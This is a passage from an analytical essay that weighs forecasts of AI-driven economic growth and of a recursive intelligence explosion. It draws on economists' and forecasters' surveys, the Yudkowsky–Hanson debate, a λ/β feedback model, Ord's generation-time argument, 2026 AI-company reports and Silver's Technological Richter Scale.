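One of the lowest estimates comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, or roughly 0.7% over a decade. According to Karger and colleagues, he thought that most of the tasks AI could affect were of low value, could not yet be automated reliably, or both. Other economists using similar methods estimated 0.25 to 1.3 points a year, depending partly on how widely businesses adopt AI.

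Acemoglu estimated the near-term effects of AI that was available or expected soon, while Davidson asked what would happen if AI could replace nearly all labour. Karger and colleagues note that such views are partly compatible because they address different questions. Acemoglu's figure is therefore weak evidence about AI that can do much more than the systems of 2024, and Davidson's argument is equally weak evidence about the next few years.

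### The 2026 survey of economists and forecasters

Davidson had found an earlier survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth in output per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100. But nobody had asked those experts to consider advanced AI. Karger and colleagues asked their own participants to do so, between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid participants for their time.

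Participants forecast the American economy under three scenarios for AI by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counted as able to do a task only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person.

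Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. The table shows median forecasts of annual output growth.

| Group | Overall forecast, 2045–2049 | Rapid scenario, 2025–2029 | Rapid scenario, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

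Even the highest of these medians is about a sixth of Davidson's threshold. Economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario imply an economy about 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecasts do. That would be a major change, but the growth rate is close to the 4.06% a year that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973.

The median forecasts are very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist's range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%. Some AI experts expected growth well above 10%, the highest value the researchers used when they combined the forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

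Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that businesses take time to adopt a technology, as they did with electricity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Slow adoption explains the forecasts for 2030 well, but it is less convincing for the late 2040s, when businesses would have had 15 years or more to adopt machines as cheap and reliable as people. Economists who still expect 3.5% growth by that time must think that other weak links will remain, or that society will choose to limit what AI does.

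The survey is good evidence of what informed people expect, but its economists may not represent the profession. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147, or about 3%, finished. They adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which made little difference to the main findings. No adjustment can show whether people willing to spend eight hours on the subject held different views from the rest.

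### American productivity in 2026

Current figures do not show explosive growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026) that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. At that rate, output per hour would take about 33 years to double.

The figure fits a modest effect from AI better than a large one, but it isn't enough to determine the effect's size. A contribution as small as Acemoglu's 0.07 points would be too small to distinguish from normal variation in the data. Output per hour also rises when businesses buy more equipment, so it isn't directly comparable with estimates of total factor productivity.

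Ordinary growth today is weaker evidence about the 2030s. Suppose a fully automated part of the economy doubles in size every year. When it makes up 0.1% of output, it adds only about 0.1 points to growth, too little to notice. Less than seven years later, it would make up about a tenth of an economy of today's size and add about 10 points. Christiano describes a similar path in his reply to Garfinkel. Such a sector should be visible before it changes the national figures, so very rapid growth in parts of the economy that need almost no human labour could be an early warning.

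### Why present growth cannot last

Karnofsky argues that our era is unusual even if AI has little effect. In "This Can't Go On", a 2021 post on his blog, he asks what would happen if the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, which sounds unremarkable. After 8,200 years it would have grown by a factor of:

1.02^8,200 = about 3 × 10^70

He estimates that our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people could not travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's. Output measures value, which can rise without more material, but it is hard to imagine it rising that far. Growth must slow, stop or collapse within 10,000 years, which is no longer than the time since farming began. Growth was also far slower for nearly all of the past, so a few centuries or millennia of growth at 2% would stand out in human history.

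The argument is strong and requires no prediction about technology. It supports the idea that the whole industrial era is exceptional, so it applies to coal and steam as much as to AI. It doesn't show that this century is more important than the next one or the last, because growth could continue for a long time before reaching the limit.

It also limits how long explosive growth could last, and the faster AI made the economy grow, the sooner that growth would have to end. At 30% a year, the economy would grow by the same factor in about 620 years, and with Hanson's doubling time of three months, it would take less than 60.

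## The argument from AI that improves AI

Fire made many other technologies possible, but people had to work out every improvement in lighting, keeping and using it. AI, by contrast, already does part of the research that produces the next AI. This is the main reason to think that AI differs in kind from fire, farming and electricity, and that it could change the world abruptly even though they did not.

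The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out this argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes Good's conclusion that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". People often repeat Good's claim that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make" but leave out his condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

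An intelligence explosion usually means rapid and accelerating AI progress caused by AI doing the research. Good's phrase "the last invention that man need ever make" also suggests that AI would be unique. But the machines would keep inventing, and one of their inventions might bring a larger transition than AI did.

"Unquestionably" was too strong. If each machine designs a better one, but the gains are 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion requires each improvement to make the following ones come faster.

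Feedback of this kind is also older than AI. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools engineers use to design better chips. In both cases people still did most of the inventing. AI may be different because it could take over a growing share of that work, perhaps eventually all of it.

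### A local jump or broad growth

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, debated Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected that one program would rewrite its own code, use its new abilities to rewrite it again, and perhaps go from roughly human level to far beyond it within weeks or less, before any rival could catch up. One of his reasons was that human brains far surpass those of other apes.

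*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) uses the first nuclear reactor as an analogy for AI that improves AI. Physicists in Chicago built the reactor in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. For most of the construction, any reaction they started died away. Once each fission caused slightly more than one further fission on average, the reaction grew. At an average of 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes.

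Hanson replied that most innovation consists of many small improvements, which people copy, sell and combine. A project that tried to do everything alone would fall behind others that traded with one another, so he expected the whole economy to speed up together. He still expected rapid growth, and forecast an economy that doubles within about a month.

Paul Christiano took a similar position in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it, and that this earlier system will already have changed the world a great deal. He called a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth in world output on record. It would also start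 to affect people sooner than Yudkowsky's takeoff, because weaker systems would already have large effects.

They disagree mainly about whether a few insights could put one project far ahead. So far, the industry looks more like what Hanson and Christiano described. Several companies have stayed fairly close to one another, and AI improves through the work of thousands of people and many AI systems, not through one program that rewrites itself. Yudkowsky can answer that the ratio has not yet passed 1, and that the Chicago reactor also gave little sign of what was coming.

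In 2021, Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave it less than 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's side, because someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour him by only about two to one, and the question was about mathematics rather than self-improvement.

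### The condition for an explosion

Economists write the loop as an equation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be research effort:

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The number λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The number β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate.

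Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. With suitable units, *R* = *A*, and dividing the equation by *A* gives the growth rate:

*A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ/β exceeds 1. The table gives one case on each side of that threshold. Both start from an estimate Chan and colleagues use, that software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. The first case uses their average of Epoch AI's estimates, and the second is invented for comparison.

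| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (ratio 1.39) | λ = 0.70, β = 1.00 (ratio 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 10.3 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 23.8 months |
| Total for nine doublings | About 17 months | About 107 months |

Nine doublings make software 512 times as good. In the first case, progress is by then more than ten times as fast as today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. The equation reaches infinity after roughly 19 months, so, like the models of hyperbolic growth, it must fail before then. In the second case, the nine doublings take almost nine years, compared with about three and a half at today's pace. With a ratio below 1, progress would therefore continue, but AI researchers alone could not keep it at today's speed.

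Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the ratio for three areas of AI research and got central figures between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% ranges were wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above 1. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a similarly uncertain estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In it, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central figure of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They thought full automation of AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, but they put the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20%.

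The best guesses are above the line, but not by enough to be confident. The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. Taken literally, it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated effort should keep the figure at 2 or less. One explanation is that computing power grew quickly over the same years and the estimate attributes some of its effect to researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this could make the ratio look too high. They also list reasons the ratio might be too low, such as leaving out improvements that developers make after the main training run.

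Even a precise ratio would not determine the timing. If λ and β were both half as large, the ratio would still be 1.39, but progress would take about 32 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop already sustains itself with present systems. By their rough calculation, it does so if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Surveyed Anthropic staff reported that a 2026 model made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but use it anyway and assume no benefit at the start:

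4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% a point

To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make the staff about nine times as productive (1.15^16), so the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself over that period. But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think newer models add more per point than older ones.

### Computing power for experiments

The equation leaves out computing power, which AI research depends on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other development work. Adding researchers without adding computers would make them wait longer to run their experiments.

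AI could make that queue very long indeed. Chan and colleagues calculate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run if expert-level systems cost no more to operate than today's. The company can generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of words) a day, and a day of research takes a model about 500,000:

10^13 ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers

They allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers, so each AI researcher would have only a tiny fraction of the computing power that a human researcher has today for testing ideas. Running the AI researchers would also use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

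Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how large useful experiments have to be. The limited data suggest that it would if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not help in that case, because they reduce the compute a given experiment needs but increase what the largest runs can achieve by the same proportion. The constraint is much weaker if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. They already extrapolate from small models to large ones, and AI might find better ways to do it. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

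Some improvements also work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers have a lot of computing power. AI researchers might therefore produce excellent algorithms that are of little use without more data centres. This seems the most serious objection to an explosion from software alone, because it casts doubt on the past data as well as the forecast. In Anthropic's own scenario of full self-improvement, as The Decoder reports it, computing power is the only limit on progress, but it may still slow progress considerably.

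### Harder ideas and Thorstad's critique

A common objection is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that in computer chips, farming and medicine, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The equation already includes this effect as β, and AI could increase the number of researchers much faster than people can. The United States took seven decades to multiply its researchers by 100, and Chan and colleagues think full automation could do the same for AI research within months or years. However, economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold at a hundred times that rate.

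The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not provided the strong evidence it needs. He cites bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He also points out that exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear growth in performance. Chess programs, for instance, have gained rating points fairly steadily while computers became many thousands of times as powerful.

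Ord's paper contains a good reply to the chess example. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. Progress that is linear in rating points is therefore exponential in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence.

But this reply also creates a problem for people who expect an explosion, because they can't say on which scale intelligence would explode. Thorstad is also right about the burden of proof, since a ratio of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 is weak evidence for something without precedent. It is still enough to make an explosion a serious possibility, which is all Chan and colleagues need to argue that governments should prepare.

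Acceleration might also be real but temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. A program that already uses 50% of its chips' capacity can improve by at most a factor of two, and then the acceleration ends. The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could rapidly get better at programming and mathematics, which is all the loop requires, without improving as quickly at work that matters to the rest of the economy.

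### Ord on how long each round takes

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on existential risk, thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, although he considers one credible. One of his reasons is that research involves more than coding, which AI has made much faster. Researchers must also decide which experiments to run, notice important conceptual problems and invent new kinds of system, and he does not think present models have shown they can do this. Even if AI could do all of it, progress might level off as the problems got more complicated.

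His paper adds a mathematical reason. The usual equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to build and train a better AI before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time needed for one trip round this loop the generation time. He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers had taken over the work of speeding up computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

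2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

If the first doubling of speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, roughly the length of a long training run today, growth eventually becomes exponential. The first four doublings take three years and nine months, and after that speed doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year, for as long as improvement remains possible.

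Ord proves that, however much each round improves the AI, its ability can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks it very unlikely that developers can achieve this. He finds it more plausible that progress would speed up, settle at a much faster exponential rate and eventually level off.

Ord acknowledges that hardly anybody expected a literal infinity. The more useful result is that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. This includes estimates of λ/β, which Ord treats as evidence but not proof.

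Even if his argument against an intelligence explosion is right, most of the practical concern about one remains. He notes that if AI only made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, people would face a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Chan and colleagues put the March figure at 1% and describe the measure as the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic based its estimate on ratings from its own models, so the rapid rise is probably more reliable than the exact percentage.

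The figure implies a smaller speed-up than many people might think. If AI did its 26% instantly and at no cost, and people moved to the rest, the work would go:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = about 1.35 times as fast

This leaves out AI's help with work that people still lead, but it fits with Anthropic's risk report from the same month. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

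Other results bear on Ord's doubts about research judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into engineering and research. AI has advanced further in engineering, but its scores on a test of reproducing published results rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect 15 months later. Anthropic also compared Claude with its own researchers at choosing the next step in real projects. Claude did about as well as the researchers in November 2025, at 51%, and scored 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The test used difficult moments, when the human was perhaps also more likely to choose badly. Choosing a next step is far from inventing a new kind of AI, but it is part of what Ord says coding leaves out.

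Researchers disagree widely about how much faster people would have to work for overall AI progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that Anthropic's figure is far too high, and a July note from METR (2026) gives an even lower figure than Redwood's.

| Who made the estimate | Speed-up of researchers needed to double AI progress |
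|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40 times |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it | About 8 times |
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| METR | About 3.5 times |

These estimates are partly guesses, and they use different definitions of a researcher's speed. If the lowest is right, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported should already have doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic says it hasn't, so either the staff overestimated their gain or computing power holds research back more than METR's note assumes. The note gives several reasons to distrust figures based on the amount of code. AI may write longer code for the same job, people use it for minor programs they would never have written otherwise, and some may simply enjoy using it.

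Chan and colleagues quote less precise accounts from two other companies. Google says its staff use AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". OpenAI says AI agents that run code help train, evaluate and secure its future models. Neither account includes a figure for how much faster research has become.

Even if AI does much of the work on each new model, progress may not speed up, because the work itself may get harder. "Recursive self-improvement", the usual name for AI that improves AI, is also used loosely. Cunningham and colleagues found uses ranging from any technology that contributes to its own improvement to full automation. A company that reports recursive self-improvement may therefore not mean that its progress has sped up.

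OpenAI's use of computing power suggests that AI is becoming more valuable as a researcher. In the six months to July 2026, the share of the company's research computing that went to AI writing code for internal use grew 100-fold. Companies do not usually move scarce chips to something that doesn't help, though they may also be betting on future gains.

### Forecasts of faster AI research

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as much growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

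Participants then estimated how particular developments would change these answers. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperformed people at month-long, open-ended research projects, while the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5%. Most participants therefore thought AI could become better than people at such research without progress tripling. Good had thought an explosion would certainly follow, but from a machine better than people at everything. The experts did consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

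The two groups were much further apart on the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid and a doubling of world energy use in one year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming faster AI progress did not close the gap. The survey had only 18 participants, so it is more useful for showing what people disagree about than for its percentages.

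In late 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a larger group of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters, made forecasts about AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of several indirect signs of automation, but no forecast of an intelligence explosion itself. On a test of hard programming problems, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards. The forecasts were far too low, although the test had only 15 problems and, as a reader pointed out, earlier models had together solved three of them.

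The panel's business forecasts were also modest. The median expert expected leading AI companies' value per employee to rise by about 40% by 2030, to $20 million. Someone who thought AI was about to replace most researchers would probably have given a much higher forecast.

People inside the AI companies expect more. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with METR's survey, because an AI could build its successor no faster than people would.

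### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI will probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. To illustrate this, they imagine all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the decade after 1925. In this scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

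If AI sped up technological change, people would still think, talk and learn at their usual speed, and many institutions would keep their old schedules. If they sped up equally, events would turn out the same and nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the century at its actual pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if the president's advisers had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

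Their argument depends on research effort in general, not only on AI research. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total mental work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Growth of 5% multiplied by 500 is 2,500%, a 26-fold increase each year. Suppose AI does 1% of all research at the start:

| | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth in total |
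|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99 | 1 | 100 | |
| After one year | 104 | 26 | 130 | 30% |
| After two years | 109 | 676 | 785 | About 500% |

In this calculation, AI's contribution goes from hardly noticeable to dominant in two years. The calculation assumes that AI effort can fully replace human effort, the same assumption that makes the explosive growth models so dramatic. Discoveries also don't increase in proportion to effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and particle physics and drug development to speed up less because those two fields need slow or expensive experiments.

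A steady tenfold speed-up would be enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. AI's abilities wouldn't have to become infinite, or even keep accelerating, so the forecast is compatible with Ord's doubts. It is also compatible with Hanson's and Christiano's view that change would be broad, since no single project has to overtake the world.

MacAskill and Moorhouse differ most from Yudkowsky in expecting a series of "grand challenges" rather than a single turning point. Many people who expect superintelligence think everything depends on one event: either people succeed in giving AI the right aims and it then solves their other problems, or they fail and lose control for good. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's view, AI might seize power, but a small group of people might also use AI to do so. Governments would have to deal with new weapons, decide whether digital minds have rights and agree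 on who owns resources in space, all within a few years.

They accept that some of these problems can wait, because well-behaved superintelligent AI could handle them. Others would arise before such AI exists, or their outcomes would already be decided by then. For example, an agreement to share power is much easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up with most of it.

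## How experts rank AI against fire, farming and electricity

Forecasts of growth and of automated research each cover one part of what AI might do. Researchers have also asked informed people to rank AI's importance against electricity, farming and fire, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver proposed in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. The blogger thezvi quotes Silver's definition of each level in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

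### Silver's ten levels

Silver borrowed two features from the scale for earthquakes. Each level stands for ten times the impact of the one below, and inventions become about ten times rarer with each step up. Levels 1 to 5 run from a passing thought in the shower to a successful flavour of crisps. The surveys discussed below give the higher levels these names:

| Level | Name | Silver's examples |
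|---|---|---|
| 6 | Technology of the year | Post-it notes, the video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars, the internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | AI taking control from humans, or another technological singularity |

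Fire is at level 9, so anyone who chooses among whole levels and thinks AI will outrank fire has to choose level 10. Silver reserves that level for a technology that changes the fate of the planet as well as humanity. That is a much stronger claim than most people who repeat Pichai's comparison probably intend.

Even level 10 would not make AI unique, because the Forecasting Research Institute, which uses the scale in its surveys, gives the rise of humans as an example of that level.

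The scale has no unit, so the ratings are Silver's own judgements. thezvi objects to Silver putting the blockchain in the 7s, above the microwave oven, and reports that readers disagreed with that order in a poll. In another poll, electricity easily beat cars and the internet, which Silver puts at the same level. Silver also judges nuclear weapons by a different standard, putting them at level 9 because they could destroy humanity, while most of the other examples are there because of what they have already done. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put nuclear weapons a level below electricity. Silver puts the printing press at the same level as farming, although none of Muehlhauser's six measures changes trend when printing arrives in Europe. The scale is therefore better for comparing people's expectations than for measuring technologies.

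### The panel and its ratings

The ratings come from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its members. The 339 experts in the first three waves were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also took part. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and the researchers pay prizes for accuracy.

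People with strong views on AI may have been more willing to join. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. The main results hardly changed when Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences.

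In the first wave, participants gave the probability that AI's net impact on society would be at each level from 5 to 10 at the end of 2040. They answered again in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the new results. The table shows average probabilities.

| | Level 7 or below | Level 8 | Level 9 or 10 |
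|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Experts, 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Experts, 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% |

In 2026 the experts gave AI a 24% chance of matching fire by 2040 (level 9) and an 11% chance of outranking it (level 10). The superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. Both groups therefore gave AI about a one-in-three chance of at least matching fire.

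The best evidence of a change of mind comes from people who answered both times. Among them, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. About three-quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The share of these experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

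The highlights of the next two waves contain no new ratings, but they include forecasts of AI's effects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to rise from 79 in 2023 to 95 in 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and to 85 if it progresses slowly. Even the rapid forecast is a gain of 16 years over 77 years, only slightly more than the 13 years Americans gained in the 77 years before 2023. The panel also expects life satisfaction to stay almost flat, however fast AI develops.

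The expected dangers are larger. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, if progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 10% chance that by 2100 an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A high rating for AI may therefore reflect fear as much as hope. The word "net" in the question also makes the ratings harder to interpret, because some participants may have subtracted the harm from the good while others counted both as impact.

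### What the averages hide

An average of 11% for level 10 may not be any expert's own estimate. The average is 11% if every expert gives level 10 an 11% chance, but also if 11 experts in 100 are certain of it and the other 89 rule it out.

The panel disagreed widely. On questions where participants could give a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. One expert saw a wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly, while another called the rapid-progress scenario "unhinged". An expert who rated AI highly argued that it is unique because it adds to human intelligence and will eventually surpass it. A more sceptical expert asked what AI would give the average citizen to buy.

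These disagreements don't follow professional lines. The four groups of experts differed significantly in 7.8% of comparisons, not much more than chance would produce.

An average level also understates the average impact, if each level really means ten times the one below. Counting the impact of a level 8 technology as 1, the experts' probabilities from 2026 give:

(0.35 × 1) + (0.24 × 10) + (0.11 × 100) = about 13.8

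The lower levels add almost nothing to the total. The average rating was only 8.06, but an impact of 13.8 is slightly above level 9, and four-fifths of it comes from the 11% chance of level 10. Silver's factor of ten is too rough to make the exact figure reliable. But the calculation shows why two people who both call AI a technology of the century can disagree enormously about the stakes if one of them also thinks level 10 is a real possibility.

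### How fire would have scored after 15 years

Participants first answered in 2025, so their ratings for 2040 are forecasts of AI's importance 15 years ahead, not its final importance. The table gives rough guesses at the level each of four older technologies had reached after 15 years.

| Technology | Starting point | Fifteen years later | Level then | Silver's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | A group carries fire into Wonderwerk Cave | A few people use it now and then | 2 | 9 |
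| Farming | People first sow wild cereals | A few villages grow plants that are still wild | 2 | 9 |
| Electricity | New York and London have generating stations, 1882 | Electricity provides at most about 5% of mechanical power in American factories | 6 or 7 | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | The United States destroys Hiroshima, 1945 | Two superpowers can destroy each other | 9 | 9 |

Silver's example of level 2 is a better way to brine a chicken that only one family knows about. Fire was at about the same level when a single group of *Homo erectus* used it in a cave. If AI is at level 8 in 2040, it will rank far higher than fire and farming did at the same age.

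That would not mean AI would overtake them. In the Stone Age, news of an invention could travel only as fast as people walked, while AI spreads through networks that already exist, so it may just reach its full effect sooner. Nearly every idea that starts at level 2 stays there, so a slow start doesn't suggest that an idea will become important later. AI's starting point is also unclear, because researchers have worked on it since the 1950s.

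### The forecasters' record

No one can check the ratings for 2040 yet, but many shorter-term forecasts have proved too low. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 before ChatGPT came out, about 80 superforecasters expected less AI progress than a small group of experts did. According to Murphy and colleagues, AI had progressed significantly more by 2025 than either group expected.

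In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, scored more recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. The table combines his results with the panel's own forecasts.

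| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 75% by 2030 (median LEAP expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
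| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

In Wave 8 of the survey, the median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. AI had nearly reached that level by 8 May, three days before the survey closed, when METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

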